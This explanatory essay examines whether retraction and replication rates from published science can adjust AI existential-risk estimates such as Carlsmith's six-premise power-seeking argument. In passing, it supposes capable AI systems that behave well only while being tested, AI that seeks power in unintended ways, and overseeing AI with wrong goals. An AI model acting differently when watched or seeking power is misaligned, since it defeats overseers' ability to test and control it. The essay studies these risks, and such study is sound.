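# Do error rates from published science apply to arguments about the risks of advanced AI?

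## The proposed comparison and the ideas behind it

An AI risk argument is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Philosophers and computer scientists have published such arguments since at least the 2000s, and some include a numerical estimate of the danger. A reader can check the reasoning behind such an estimate step by step. A cruder approach is to ask what share of all the arguments that look about as good have flaws serious enough to undermine their conclusions. This share is called the error rate.

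Nobody has measured an error rate for AI risk arguments. Researchers have measured several for published science, mainly by counting the papers that journals withdraw and the findings that hold up when another team repeats the study. One proposal is to apply those rates to AI risk arguments. They might be too low, about right, or even too high. The two kinds of work might also have so little in common that the rates don't apply at all.

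Error rates from published science have been applied to arguments about risk before. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the chance of a hidden flaw in the argument may be much larger than one in a billion. The paper combines the two chances in a formula. For the chance of a flaw, it uses the retraction rate of biomedical papers as a lower limit, since a paper can be seriously wrong without being retracted. Its test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where the risk estimates came from physics and calculation, both of which play a much smaller part in arguments about future AI.

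### Carlsmith's six premises

The standard example of an AI risk argument with numbers attached is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on global risks. He starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable planner with the wrong goals would have a reason to seek it. The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems ("advanced, planning, strategically aware"). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve.

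Carlsmith then gives six premises and assigns each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
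| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, a drastic cut in the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

The answer is about 5%. A risk estimate of this form, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps, is a risk decomposition.

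Carlsmith supports some of the six numbers more fully than others. The 65% for premise 1 is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which draws on other investigations at Open Philanthropy and is not defended in the report. Carlsmith gives premise 3 much more attention. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but is less sure that it would be hard to build one that only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets. Carlsmith also expects ordinary testing to catch many bad systems before release. Premise 5 gets 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less than the defeat of the whole species. Carlsmith admits to not having thought very much about premise 6.

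Carlsmith asks readers to hold all of this "very lightly". The result is about 1% with every premise at its low end and about 40% with every premise at its high end, and the central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood. The method also has biases. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the product, and it is hard to imagine what one would believe about premise 5 if the first four had already come true. As a check, Carlsmith recast the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This check is weak, as Carlsmith more or less concedes, because the six-premise version had become a habit by then. Carlsmith has since raised the overall estimate.

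### Flawed arguments and false conclusions

The word "flawed" needs some care when applied to an argument like this. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual definitions. A deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are actually true. "All toasters are made of gold; everything made of gold is a time-travel device; so all toasters are time-travel devices" is valid but unsound, because its premises are false.

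An argument can fail these tests and still have a true conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives roughly this example: every pope lives in the Vatican, and John Paul II lives in the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. The premises and conclusion were all true during his papacy, but the same reasoning would imply that everyone else living there was a pope too. Finding a flaw in an argument therefore doesn't show that its conclusion is false. A flawed argument, a false conclusion, and a conclusion that is true for some other reason are separate things, and mathematics has clear examples of them because mathematicians can often eventually establish who was right.

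In 1961 Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem in abstract algebra that many people went on to use. In 2002 Amnon Neeman outlined a counterexample, which meant that the theorem itself was false, as well as its proof. *Proof errors*, by the cryptographer Bernstein, lists this case among many others, including a 2007 retraction in which Semyon Alesker wrote of a theorem published eight years earlier, "We do not know if Theorem A is true". Anyone who has just learned of a flaw in an argument is in the same position, because the conclusion has lost its support but could still be true.

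By contrast, the unbalanced group theorem is true, even though its 1986 proof depends on a false assertion. The theorem is part of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of roughly 15,000 pages that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. In October 2026 the company Axiom released a version of the whole classification in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that this work turned up counterexamples to the assertion. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves the theorem by another route. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, plus a larger number of misprints, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses, none of which overturned the classification.

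Part of a flawed argument can also still be useful. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found an error in it eleven years later. Heawood used part of Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough, but a correct proof for four came only in 1976. Similarly, an AI risk argument with a bad step might still support a smaller risk than its author claimed.

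The textbook definition of soundness suits Carlsmith's argument badly. Carlsmith's own numbers imply about a 95% chance that at least one of the six premises is false, which would make the argument almost certainly unsound if it were a deductive proof of catastrophe. But Carlsmith's conclusion is a probability, so the argument needs good reasoning behind the six numbers and a correct way of combining them. Ord and colleagues offer a more suitable standard, which is whether a theory or model is adequate, meaning accurate enough for its purpose. Their example is Newtonian mechanics, which is adequate in many situations but useless for calculating electron orbitals. A risk argument is sound in this looser sense if it is adequate for the estimate that somebody draws from it. It would be unsound if, say, a key word changed its meaning between premises 3 and 4, or if a step that was given 40% should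 have been given 4%.

If a critic shows that premise 3 rests on a confusion of that kind, the 5% estimate loses its support, but the real risk could be lower or higher. Carlsmith points out that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive to do so, and a system lacking one of the three APS properties might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for these cases. The estimate entirely leaves out disasters that do not centre on power-seeking AI, such as AI that empowers the wrong people. Reaching 2070 without a catastrophe would not show that the argument was flawed, because a sound estimate of 5% leaves a 95% chance of that outcome.

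### Choosing a reference class

To estimate the chance of a flaw, a reader counts how often flaws occurred in a set of past cases, called a reference class. An insurer pricing a policy for a 22-year-old driver can look up accidents among drivers who live in the same city, are the same age, or own the same car. The driver belongs to all of these groups, but the groups have different accident rates, and nothing about the driver determines which rate to use. This is the reference class problem. Combining the groups helps at first, but each added detail leaves fewer drivers to count, and a group that matches the driver in every respect contains only that driver.

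The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which also starts from car insurance, suggests that the choice of data might shift an accident estimate by about 20%, an amount insurers can tolerate. Rarer events are harder to estimate. The essay quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015 but could count as a failed negotiation, a country's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency.

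The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability, not just the one that defines it as a frequency. Devanesan (2023) draws on this argument in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* to answer a proposal from medicine that tries to avoid the problem by treating the probability as a degree of belief about one particular patient. Devanesan replies that the doctor still has to decide which objective facts should constrain that belief, which again means choosing between reference classes. Hájek finds similar choices in other interpretations. Somebody has to say how to divide up the possibilities if probability means an even division among them, or which features belong to a set-up if it means the set-up's tendency to produce a result. A theorist can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs,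 but then it is unclear why anyone should act on them. Hájek suggests treating probability as conditional from the start, so that the driver has one probability as a 22-year-old and another as a city resident, with no single true one. That resolves the puzzle about what probability is, but the insurer still has to pick a number.

According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but they cannot solve it for an individual case. They are therefore more useful to an insurer, who makes thousands of predictions, than to a reader of Carlsmith's report, who makes only one.

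That report could belong to at least four classes. It looks like a scientific paper, with an abstract, stated assumptions, sensitivity tests and a long bibliography. It is also a philosophical argument, since much of it consists of drawing distinctions and working out what follows from them. It is a technology forecast, because it gives a date by which events will confirm or refute its premises. It could also pass for a policy report, because it comes from a foundation that funds work on the problem.

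A reader who has settled on a class must still decide what counts as an error. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies that imply a wrong dose in about 1–2% of drug administrations, a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of the statistical results had mistakes, and audits that found an error rate of around 88% for working spreadsheets. In mathematics, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport judged from 51 reviews by George Bergman that exactly a third of the papers contained an error, a count that Bernstein reproduces. Lamport counted any incorrect statement that the author had believed, whether or not the main result survived it. Most of these figures are therefore of little help to a reader of a risk report, who wants to know how often a conclusion loses its support.

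The essay on AI risk probabilities goes further and argues that extinction from AI has no reference class because it is so unlike anything that has happened before. That claim is about the event, however, and not about arguments that the event will happen. Animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution may well be poor comparisons for a loss of control over AI, but people have argued about new technologies and abstract questions for centuries, and many of those arguments have had time to be proved wrong. An argument about AI risk therefore has too many possible reference classes, which makes it hard to choose one.

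Carlsmith also tried a version of this exercise. The report mentions a background sense that visions of the future "of this type (whatever that is)" are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. Carlsmith also worried that friends and colleagues mostly shared the concern about AI, and made rough allowance for both doubts in the six probabilities. Anyone who applies an outside error rate to the 5% estimate therefore risks counting part of the same doubt twice.

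### Three differences that might block the transfer

AI risk arguments differ from published science in their content, their checking and their subject. Most are conceptual arguments, which rest mainly on definitions, general principles and reasoning, and very little on measurement. A mistake in a definition may be harder to find than a mistake in data. Many of the arguments never went through vetting, which is organised checking by people other than the authors through peer review, replication or commissioned review, so they may still contain errors that a journal's referees would have removed. They also concern systems that nobody had built when the authors were writing, so the authors could not test their premises on those systems.

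## How an error rate changes a risk estimate

To revise a risk estimate, a reader needs the error rate, the estimate itself, and the chance of the catastrophe if the argument behind the estimate is flawed. Ord and colleagues combine these three numbers using the basic rules of probability.

### The formula

Let X stand for the catastrophe, A for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "the argument is unsound". The catastrophe could happen in either case. The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

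P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A)

The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Using this rule on both terms gives the formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

The vertical bar means "given". A risk report supplies P(X|A), the chance of the catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound. P(¬A) is the error rate, and P(A) is one minus the error rate. P(X|¬A) is the chance of the catastrophe given that the argument is flawed.

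In their one-in-a-billion example, Ord and colleagues suppose that the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The second term is then one in a million. The first term is still about one in a billion, so the total is just over one in a million, roughly a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same problem applies to a report that calls the catastrophe impossible, because the second term stays the same even when the first is zero. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, similarly distinguishes the confidence that an argument gives its conclusion from the lower confidence that a reader should have after allowing for errors in the argument.

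Ord and colleagues recommend the method mainly for tiny risks with very high stakes. If the stated risk is moderately high, they write, a small error term might only change it from 10% to 10.001%. They agree with the objection that, in general, doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it. But their own cases start so close to zero that almost any value of P(X|¬A) is higher. For the same reason, doubt would lower an estimate close to 100%.

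Both points are easier to see if the formula is rearranged:

P(X) = P(X|A) + P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)]

Allowing for error changes the risk estimate by the error rate multiplied by the difference between the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it is flawed. If the two risks are equal, the error rate makes no difference. The two risks can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, so the estimate can't change by more than the error rate.

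### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into three parts. The background theory has to be adequate (T), the model that applies it to the case has to be adequate (M), and the calculations have to be correct (C). To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for instance, an astronomer might take Newtonian mechanics as the theory, build a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the two bodies, and then calculate their paths. The probability that the whole argument is sound is

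P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

P(C) is unconditional because people can do the arithmetic rightly or wrongly whatever their assumptions are. The model depends on the theory, so its probability assumes that the theory is adequate.

All three failures have happened. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat, so his theory was inadequate. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another required metric ones.

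Small chances of error also build up over a long argument. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an accelerator in New York State, used about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far larger than the risk it was meant to estimate.

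Most of the doubt about Carlsmith's argument concerns its theory, such as the claim that power helps with almost any goal, and its model, meaning the six premises and how they fit together. The calculation is a product of six numbers, which anyone can check in a minute. Ord and colleagues collected error rates for drug doses and spreadsheets, which mostly measure mistakes in calculation. For theories and models, they give historical cases but no rates. Their rates therefore cover the part of an AI risk argument that is least likely to be wrong.

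### Worked examples for AI

The table applies the formula to several possible estimates of the risk from AI. The error rates and the risks in the third column are illustrations, since nobody has measured either.

| Stated risk | Error rate | Risk if the argument is flawed | Revised risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | anything from 0% to 100% | 5.0% to 5.1% |
| 5% | 50% | 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 50% | 20% | 12.5% |
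| 90% | 50% | 5% | 47.5% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 1% | about 0.1% |

The first row uses the bottom of the 0.1–1% range that Ord and colleagues take from biomedical retractions. Even an error rate of 1% would leave a stated risk of 5% between 4.95% and 5.95%. Carlsmith's central estimate varies by more than that with his mood. Error rates this low would therefore barely affect his conclusion, even if they applied equally to arguments about AI.

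A 50% error rate can raise or lower a 5% risk estimate, depending on P(X|¬A), the probability of X if the argument is flawed. In these two rows, the risk falls to 3% in one case and rises to 12.5% in the other. Someone who learns only that half of all such arguments are flawed therefore can't tell whether to worry less or more.

The direction of the correction is much clearer for extreme estimates. If half of such arguments are flawed, and the risk is 5% when the argument is flawed, a stated risk of 90% falls to 47.5%. A 47.5% chance of catastrophe would still be appalling. A high error rate alone is therefore a poor reason to dismiss an alarming argument, because the 50% chance that the argument is sound contributes 45 percentage points to the estimate.

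The last row concerns reassuring arguments. An AI company might write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) separates the probability stated in such a claim from the confidence that the argument for it deserves. The paper gives the example of a forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow and whose sunny forecasts have been right 95% of the time. That record is separate from the forecast itself. Similarly, a company could claim that a disaster has a one in a million chance, and a regulator could be 90% confident in the argument for that figure. If the risk is 1% when the argument fails, the revised risk is about one in a thousand. Lowering the company's figure to one in a billion would change almost nothing, because nearly all of the risk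 comes from the chance that the argument fails.

High confidence in a safety case is also hard to get. Barrett and colleagues analyzed a small fragment of one, about the risk that criminals would use an AI system for cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, and to be 95% confident in all of it, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each. This assumes the components are independent and all have to hold, so a case with several separate lines of support for the same claim might reach the same overall confidence with less confidence in each component.

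### The risk if the argument is flawed

Ord and colleagues call P(X|¬A) the hardest part of the formula to estimate. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom uses the same reasoning and suggests that this probability "may be fairly high". He adds that the possibility of error often dominates when a risk involves new technology or complex social dynamics, and AI involves both.

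An error rate is hard to convert into a risk estimate because the argument for AI risk could be flawed in many different scenarios. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) discusses a set of assumptions under which the argument would fail, roughly that there are objective moral truths and that a superintelligent AI would discover them and act on them. If these assumptions are true, the risk is presumably low. Häggström concludes that this possibility should lower the estimate, but not to zero, because the assumptions might be false.

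Other flaws would make the risk higher. Carlsmith's 5% estimate relies partly on ordinary testing, so it is too low if capable systems behave well only while people are testing them. Some flaws would leave the risk about the same. For example, he might be wrong about why companies would build these systems, but they might build them anyway for another reason.

The RHIC analysis turned out to have a flaw that few people would have guessed. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the stars are still here after billions of years of natural particle collisions. In 2005, five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. They corrected for this and got a yearly risk below one in a trillion, lower than the original limit.

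P(X|¬A) is an average over all the ways the argument could be flawed, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 5%. If the argument is flawed, there is a 50% chance that the risk is 0.1%, a 40% chance that it is still 5%, and a 10% chance that it is 60%. The average is about 8%, and three-quarters of that comes from the 60% case. With a 50% error rate, the estimate would rise from 5% to about 6.5%, even though nine out of ten flaws in this example would leave the risk at 5% or lower. A reader who considers only the most typical flaw would therefore set P(X|¬A) much too low.

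Forecasts of AI risk don't help much in choosing P(X|¬A), the risk that remains if a particular argument fails. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a group of concerned participants put it at 25%. With a 50% error rate, using these figures for P(X|¬A) would turn a stated risk of 5% into either 2.6% or 15%. Both groups had also taken the arguments for AI risk into account, so their figures are not estimates of P(X|¬A).

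Lohn prefers to leave the unknown part of an estimate unassigned. In his example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This supports 80% confidence that Mustard is guilty, but the other 20% is not evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness can still accuse the right person. Lohn treats experts on AI the same way. If an analyst thinks an expert is 30% reliable, and the expert gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of none, the analyst records 6% for catastrophe, 24% against it and 70% as ignorance.

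Applying the same method to a stated risk of 5% with a 50% error rate gives 2.5% for catastrophe, 47.5% against and 50% ignorance. The risk could then be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%, the same limits the formula gives when P(X|¬A) is 0% and 100%. Reporting this range is more candid than reporting a single guess, but the range is so wide that someone deciding whether to fund a safety programme or delay a product would probably end up guessing P(X|¬A) anyway.

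Another approach is to ask how low P(X|¬A) would have to be for an activity to be acceptable, as Ord and colleagues do for the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, P(X|¬A) would have to be below 0.15%. They think nobody should assume a figure that low without a substantial argument for it. The AI company with the one in a million claim would also find this test hard to meet. If the regulator would accept a risk of one in 100,000 and used a 10% error rate, P(X|¬A) would have to be below about 0.009%.

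This reasoning could seem to forbid almost everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism links dropping a pencil to a disaster, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel out. That reply applies less well to advanced AI, because people have proposed mechanisms by which building it could cause a catastrophe and not building it would avoid one.

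### Counting the same doubt twice

The formula treats the stated risk as P(X|A), but authors do not always report that number. The essay *What's this probability you're reporting?* imagines a person who gives an event a 90% probability and, when told that this is very confident, replies that it is only an "inside view" figure based on their own models. The essay calls such figures ambiguous and recommends reporting credences, meaning overall degrees of belief. One commenter suggests that an inside-view figure is the probability of the event given that the model is correct, which would make it P(X|A). A credence already includes the author's doubts about the model, so it is the author's estimate of P(X).

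People who work on AI risk use both kinds of number. According to a comment on the essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk research group, commonly distinguish an "inside-view model" from a "belief", which also accounts for errors in the model and the opinions of equally well-informed people. An error rate should be applied to the inside-view number, because applying it to the belief would count some of the same doubt twice.

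Carlsmith's 5% is somewhere in between, because he tried to "hazily incorporate" his general doubts into the six premise probabilities. A premise probability can include this kind of doubt. Suppose the reasoning for premise 3 has a 50% chance of being sound, and that premise 3 deserves a probability of 60% if the reasoning is sound and 20% if it isn't. The formula then gives 40%, which happens to be Carlsmith's figure. If a critic who shared these numbers applied the 50% error rate again to the 40%, premise 3 would fall to 30% and the final estimate would fall from 5.1% to 3.9%, even though the critic had found no new problem with the argument.

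General caution has an even larger effect when an author applies it to several premises. If Carlsmith had cut each of his six probabilities by a tenth because such predictions tend to be wrong, his final estimate would have fallen by almost half, from 5.1% to 2.7%. An author who does this has in effect already applied a large error rate, and has also assumed that the risk is zero whenever the argument fails.

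A critic can still think that an author allowed for too little doubt. The critic should then remove the author's allowance before applying their own. Suppose Carlsmith's estimate would have been 8% without any general doubts. A critic who applies a 50% error rate, and puts the risk at 1% if the argument is flawed, should arrive at 4.5%. Starting from the published 5% would give 3%. Carlsmith doesn't report how much he took off, and he may not know.

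*A model based approach to AI existential risk* built a computer model on Carlsmith's decomposition. People who discussed it recommended giving outside considerations, such as market interest rates, the same weight as the model's result. This is equivalent to applying a 50% error rate and using the outside estimate as P(X|¬A). The correction is reasonable if the people who supplied the model's inputs assumed that the reasoning was sound, but excessive if they had already adjusted for the same considerations.

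### Flaws that premise probabilities leave out

An author can lower the probability of a doubtful premise, but this does not correct for a step the author never thought of or a mistake about how the steps fit together. Engineers who estimate the chance of nuclear accidents make a comparable distinction. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) separates uncertainty about a model's completeness from uncertainty about its inputs and about the model itself. An earlier NRC draft includes under completeness both phenomena that nobody has recognised and known factors that analysts have no agreed way to include. The guidance recommends considering monitoring and corrective action for this kind of uncertainty, which is sensible for a power plant but harder to arrange for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

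A missing step can move an estimate up or down. If an AI takeover also requires a condition that Carlsmith never considered, and that condition has a 50% chance of being met, the estimate should fall to about 2.6%. An overlooked route to catastrophe would raise the estimate, and the percentage point or two that Carlsmith adds for other routes covers only those he could imagine.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how large these effects can be. He examines a risk decomposition by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in which humanity survives if any one of four protections works. Technical barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If both fail, powerful AI could have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people could detect and disable the dangerous systems. If each protection has a 50%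 chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 6.25%.

The philosophers suggest adding a catch-all protection for survival stories they haven't thought of. Giving it a 50% chance of failing halves the result to 3.125%. If the catch-all contained four separate protections, each with a 50% chance of failing, the result would be 0.39%. Grossi argues that there is no sensible way to choose between such numbers, because nobody knows how many unknown protections exist. This is a strong objection to putting a precise figure on the catch-all, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that the list is complete.

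The four protections may also overlap. Grossi notes that people would probably use AI to oversee powerful AI, and that this works only if the overseeing AI has the right goals. So if the attempt to give AI the right goals fails, some methods of oversight fail too. Allowing for this raises the chance of doom from 6.25% to about 9.4%. He gets about 10.4% by also treating a research ban as a form of oversight. The exact figures depend on dividing probability evenly between options that nobody can rank, a method Grossi acknowledges is controversial. He also describes a possible failure that does not fit the decomposition, in which a ban on AI research fails after years of reduced funding and researchers are then less able to oversee the powerful AI that somebody eventually builds.

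The statistician Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination by multiplying the probabilities of six stages he would have to get through. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky observes that after Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of success, while prediction markets implied 74%. Yudkowsky's main explanation is that the probability of each later stage has to assume that Trump had already passed all the earlier ones, and a candidate who can do that is much stronger than he first appeared. A single upset can't prove that the original numbers were wrong, but it illustrates how six estimates that each look reasonable can have a misleading product.

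No author can fully fix these problems from inside the argument. Ord and colleagues observe that an author can allow for errors in parts of an argument, for example by giving two separate reasons for the same claim, but that allowing for the failure of the whole argument takes a further argument at a higher level. Applying an outside error rate is one such argument, and it could also be wrong. They suppose that their own method has a 90% chance of being mistaken, in which case readers should accept reports at face value. The one in a billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million, because the remaining 10% chance that the method is right multiplies the estimate by a hundred.

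For a decomposition like Carlsmith's, the most useful error rate would count only flaws that the premise probabilities cannot account for, such as a missing step, a wrong structure, or a word that changes meaning between premises. A rate that also counted arguments with false premises would be too high, because the premise probabilities already account for the possibility that a premise is false.

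## What retraction and replication rates measure

Researchers have counted retracted papers, studies that failed to replicate, and mistakes in numbers, formulas and code. Some of these problems undermine a paper's conclusion, but many don't, and plenty of undermined conclusions are never counted. Nobody has measured how often arguments in published science have missing steps, wrong structures or words that change meaning partway through.

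### Retraction

Ord and colleagues took their range of 0.1–1% from a 2007 analysis by Murat Cokol and colleagues of MEDLINE, a database that covers more than 5,000 biomedical journals. The journals had retracted 6.3 of every 100,000 papers. Cokol's team used a statistical model to estimate what the rate would be if every journal's papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Their estimate of 0.1–1% is roughly 16 to 160 times the raw figure, so nearly all the retractions it includes are hypothetical.

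Journals retract a growing share of the papers they publish. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati et al., 2026) analysed 107 million papers published from 1992 to 2021. Journals have retracted about 31,000 of them (0.03%). The retraction rate doubled about every 5.6 years over the period, reaching 0.12% for papers published in 2021. If the trend has continued, journals will eventually retract about 0.2% of papers published in 2026.

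The rise in retractions doesn't show that papers have become worse. Retraction Watch's *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign* (2013) covers an early dispute about the cause of the rise, in which Daniele Fanelli argued that journals had become more willing to retract invalid papers. A commentator agreed but added that misconduct might also be increasing.

Retraction rates also differ widely between publishers. According to *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026), Elsevier has retracted about 4 papers in every 10,000 and Hindawi about 320. Honest mistakes are unlikely to vary by a factor of 80 between publishers, so most of the gap probably comes from fraud and from how actively each publisher searches for it. A single incident can also account for most of a publisher's retractions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has retracted 5.65 papers per 10,000, but 98.3%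 of those retractions relate to one incident, and without it the rate would be about 0.1.

Ord and colleagues set fraud aside and wrote that most retractions come from unintentional error, citing a study that found this for 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002. Later work reversed that finding. Retraction Watch's *Majority of retractions are due to misconduct* (2012) describes a study in which researchers supplemented the journals' often vague notices with news stories and reports from the US Office of Research Integrity, and changed the recorded cause of 158 retractions. They attributed 67.4% of retractions to misconduct and 21.3% to error. In a more recent count limited to one field, RheumNow's *Retractions in Rheumatology* (2026), misconduct accounts for 75.3% of 381 retracted papers and data errors for 14.9%.

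This matters when applying retraction rates to arguments about AI risk, because a reader of Carlsmith's report is not worried that he faked it. If error accounts for about a fifth of retractions, journals have retracted only about one in 4,000 papers from 2021 for an honest mistake. The misconduct figure also includes plagiarism and duplicate publication, which made up 24% of the retractions in the 2012 study, even though a plagiarised argument can be sound.

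Retraction also misses many serious errors, so Ord and colleagues used the retraction rate only as a lower limit. For example, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) writes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that mathematicians rarely correct mistakes in public, so false theorems stay in print while specialists share the corrections informally. He used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas. It flagged mistakes in five, including one he had co-written, and all five mistakes were real.

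### Replication

A replication is a test of an earlier study's finding with new data. In the best-known project, published in 2015, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. Nearly all the originals had reported a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, but only about 36% of the replications did.

The largest recent project is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, which sampled social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports repeats of 274 claims from 164 of these papers. Its main criterion for replication was a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, and 49.3% of the papers met it. About 40% of the repeats found no significant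 effect, and about 10% found a significant effect with an opposing pattern. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats. Small samples in the repeats can't explain most of the failures, since the median repeat had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one.

The replication rate depends heavily on the criterion for success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria, and the share of successful replications ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most generous criterion pools the old data with the new, so the original result counts as part of the evidence for itself. The strictest requires the original effect to fall within the replication's margin of error, so a replication that finds a real but much smaller effect counts as a failure.

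None of these figures measures the share of findings that are false. A repeat can miss a real effect by chance, or the researchers running it can make mistakes. They also have to decide what counts as the same study. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A later team could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country, and the right choice depends on which features of the original mattered. A successful repeat doesn't prove the finding true either, because both studies may rely on the same faulty measure. The sample is also selective, because it includes only positive results and Tyner and colleagues completed repeats for 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers, mostly those that were practical to repeat.

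The SCORE teams also checked papers without collecting new data, as the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes. One team reran the original analysis on the original data for 143 papers. It got approximately the same result for 74% of them and precisely the same result for 54%. The approximate figure was 91% when the authors had shared both data and code, and 38% when the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Some of the failures therefore reflect missing information rather than mistakes in the papers. Even this kind of check is often impossible, because data were available for only 24% of 600 sampled papers.

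Another SCORE team gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts, who chose how to answer the original question. In 74% of these reanalyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the paper. Another 24% found no effect or an unclear one, and 2% found the opposite. Only 34% got nearly the same effect size, so analysts often reached the paper's conclusion with a different estimate of the effect.

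The Center for Open Science reports that the different SCORE measures are only weakly related to one another. Since rates don't transfer well even between different tests of the same social science literature, anyone applying them to arguments about AI should be cautious. However, people could predict whether a particular claim would replicate, with a success rate of 76% or 78% depending on the method. A reader who looks closely at one argument may likewise judge it more accurately than someone who relies on the average rate for its whole class.

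### Slips in calculation and code

The SCORE reruns detect some calculation mistakes, but researchers can also look for them directly. The 11% figure for flawed statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* came from such a search, and most of those flaws were rounding and transcription errors. Mistakes like these usually don't change a paper's conclusion, but occasionally they invalidate it, as when a data-processing mistake reversed the handedness of protein structures and led to the retraction of five prominent papers.

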